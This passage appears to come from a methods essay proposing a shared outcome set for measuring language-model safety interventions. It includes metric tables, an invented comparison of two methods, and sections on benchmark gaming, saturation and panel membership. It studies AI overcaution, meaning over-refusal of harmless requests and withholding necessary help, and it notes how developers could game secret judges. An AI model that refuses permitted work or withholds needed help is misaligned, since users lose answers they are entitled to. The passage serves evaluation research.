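| Outcome | Formula | Usable instrument | Place in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response rate | harmful answers ÷ plainly harmful requests | AILuminate's public practice requests, or HarmBench | every study |
| Attack success rate | harmful answers ÷ requests that include an attack | a published collection of attacks, with fixed attempts | every study |
| Over-refusal rate | refusals ÷ harmless requests | XSTest or OR-Bench | every study |
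| General ability | exam score with the intervention − score without it | one knowledge exam and one mathematics exam | every study |
| Delay and cost | time with the intervention ÷ time without it; extra cost per 1,000 requests | timings from the other tests | every study |
| Robustness to an adapting opponent | attack success rate within an agreed number of attempts | outside testers | studies that claim protection from attackers |
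| Withheld help | necessary actions missing ÷ all necessary actions | expert checklists like those of Gringras | studies of high-stakes advice |
| Severity | total severity score ÷ harmful requests | no validated general scale | optional |
| Stability across rewordings | groups with both answers and refusals ÷ all groups | groups of rewordings checked by people | optional |

### An invented comparison

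Suppose a team tests two methods, A and B, on the same model with 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests. The table also gives estimates for 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | No intervention | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, of 200 | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Harmless requests refused, of 250 | 10 (4%) | 50 (20%) | 15 (6%) |
| Harmful answers prevented per 10,000 requests | – | 30 | 20 |
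| Wrongful refusals added per 10,000 requests | – | 1,584 | 198 |

Two completely accurate papers could rank interventions A and B in opposite orders. A would rank first in a paper that reported only harmful answers, because it had half as many as B. In a paper that reported only over-refusal, B would rank above A, and using no intervention would rank above both.

Each estimate for 10,000 requests is the change in rate multiplied by the number of requests it applies to. Method A lowers the harmful response rate by 30 percentage points, which prevents 30 harmful answers among 100 harmful requests. It raises over-refusal by 16 points, which adds 1,584 wrongful refusals among 9,900 harmless requests.

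Choosing A over B would prevent 10 more harmful answers but cause 1,386 more wrongful refusals, or about 139 for each harmful answer prevented. A developer whose model might help someone build a weapon could accept that tradeoff, but one worried about mild insults probably would not.

The number of wrongful refusals added for each additional harmful answer prevented depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 10% of requests were harmful, choosing A instead of B would add only about 13. The number also depends on whether ordinary requests resemble those in the test. If only one harmless request in 20 sounds dangerous, and neither method adds refusals to the rest, A would add about 79 wrongful refusals and B about 10, so choosing A would add about 7 for each additional harmful answer prevented.

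The difference in harmful response rates between A and B is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200), or about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. A is therefore probably safer than B, but the advantage could be small or large. This calculation treats the two sets of replies as independent, but both methods received the same requests, so a paired analysis would usually give a narrower interval.

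B's effect on refusals is uncertain. With B, the model refused only five more harmless requests than it did without an intervention, an increase of 2 points with an interval from about −2 to 6. The estimate of 198 added refusals could therefore be anything from a small reduction to an increase of nearly 600. But the model clearly refuses less with B than with A, since the interval for that difference runs from about 8 to 20 points.

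### Objections to a fixed set

**Researchers will optimise for whatever the set contains.** Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat this as a common problem in AI evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. It is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Gringras suggests that this explains why models withhold help, because developers who penalise harmful statements and ignore omissions will get fewer harmful statements but no fewer omissions. The IatroBench data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would have a larger gap between the help they give doctors and the help they give patients, but found almost no relationship among the five models analysed.

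Simple ways of gaming the results are harder when the set includes outcomes that trade off against each other. A method that lowers harm by refusing more will score worse on over-refusal, and one that replaces refusals with vague replies may score worse on ability. A team could still tune its method to the particular requests in XSTest. Using new requests for the final test would help, as would keeping some secret. MLCommons keeps its official requests confidential and has others in reserve. It also conceals its judge, because a developer who used the judge as a filter could get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe.

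Keeping the test requests secret makes testing harder for small laboratories, which would have to ask whoever holds the requests to run the test. A workable compromise would be to use a public dataset in every study and also a secret one for methods that developers intend to deploy.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models score near the highest result anyone has achieved. They calculated a saturation index for 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores divided by the standard error of that gap.

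Suppose the five best safety methods answer between 94% and 96% of 250 harmless requests. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of requests, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. This gives an index of 0.94, which they class as very high. Using all 250 requests would give 0.35, or moderate. When they made the same change across their 60 benchmarks, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar but only 18% remained in the same category, so the figure of 29 is a rough guide.

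Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated. Older ones tended to be somewhat more saturated, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to refresh their questions regularly and decide in advance when to revise or retire a test.

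Saturation is a reason to replace a benchmark, but not to drop the outcome it measures. Wrongful refusals will still matter after every good method passes XSTest. A saturated benchmark can also remain useful for detecting damage. For example, the self-reminder greatly lowered the score on MATH500, where the undefended model was already close to perfect.

A school, a bank and a company that sells security-testing software face different threats. A common set might distract them from their own concerns, but a core outcome set is only a minimum, so each can add whatever it needs. AILuminate's contextual hazards show how a common standard can allow for some differences, but its limits show how hard this is. The standard treats every region the same way, and Ghosh and colleagues wrote its requests and guidelines in American English, in line with US cultural norms.

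The core outcomes are useful across settings because readers can apply their own assumptions to them. In the invented comparison, a bank and a school could start from the same four counts, estimate what share of their own requests is harmful, and reasonably choose different methods.

AILuminate gives a system a grade for each hazard and a single overall grade, so that people without technical knowledge can make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy it. A total score across harm and over-refusal would also be easier to use than separate scores, but it would be much less informative because it would hide a judgement about how much each matters.

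In the invented comparison, A avoids harm on 90% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while B scores 80% and 94%. B has the higher simple average, 87 to 85. If avoiding harm counts twice as much as answering harmless requests, A scores higher, 86.7 to 84.7. A leads whenever avoiding harm receives more than about 58% of the weight, and no experiment can show whether 58% is too much or too little. Ulurmak and Kurban also argue for reporting capability, behaviour under safety tests and developers' disclosures separately. A study can add a total if it publishes the separate outcomes and explains its weights.

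### Who should sit on the panel

In medicine, the patient usually receives both the benefit of a treatment and its side effects. With inference-time safety interventions, these often fall on different people, so no single group can judge both from experience as a patient can. For example, a filter that blocks help with fraud protects people who may never have used the chatbot, but when it blocks a harmless question, the user goes without an answer.

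A panel would therefore need at least two groups in place of patients. One would be ordinary users, especially those whose legitimate questions sound dangerous, such as nurses, security researchers and people asking about drugs or self-harm. The other would represent people whom harmful answers could hurt, including victims of fraud, harassment and abuse. Someone who has lost money to a scam may rate how much over-refusal matters very differently from someone who couldn't get medical advice.

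The remaining members would include developers who deploy these systems, researchers from small laboratories, experts in particular harms, and regulators. Small laboratories need a real say because they know which tests they can afford. Developers know what is practical, but they have an interest in omitting outcomes on which their products do badly. The COS-STAD rule, under which an outcome passes only if 70% of every group rates it highly, would stop developers from outvoting users. It would also let developers block an outcome on their own, so the panel should publish each group's votes.

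Anyone could join AILuminate's working group, but the members were mainly researchers and engineers, and the process had no public comment period. *Survey indicated that core outcome set development is increasingly including patients* raises the concern that the outcomes researchers measure may not match the priorities of patients and the public. Similarly, a panel that drew its candidate outcomes only from papers on safety filters would miss any outcomes those papers left out.

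The COMET Handbook recommends interviews or focus groups with people whose views are missing from published studies. Where resources are limited, developers can consult an advisory group instead, though the handbook gives the group's views less weight than research findings. For language models, interviewers could ask users what happened after a refusal and whether they rephrased the question, found help elsewhere or gave up. The answers might lead the panel to add an outcome that nobody has proposed.

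Users should also help define each outcome. In IatroBench, the physicians who used the short rubric gave low omission scores because the rubric accepted any practical way forward. A patient who can't easily reach an emergency department might have questioned that rule before anyone scored a reply.

Tugwell and colleagues warn that reaching agreement can take up to six years, although a group with enough existing data can finish within 12 months. Six years would be too long for language models, but a panel could publish a short first version within a year and set a date to review it. This would follow the example of OMERACT, which treats all its guidelines as "preliminary" and revises them as new data arrive.
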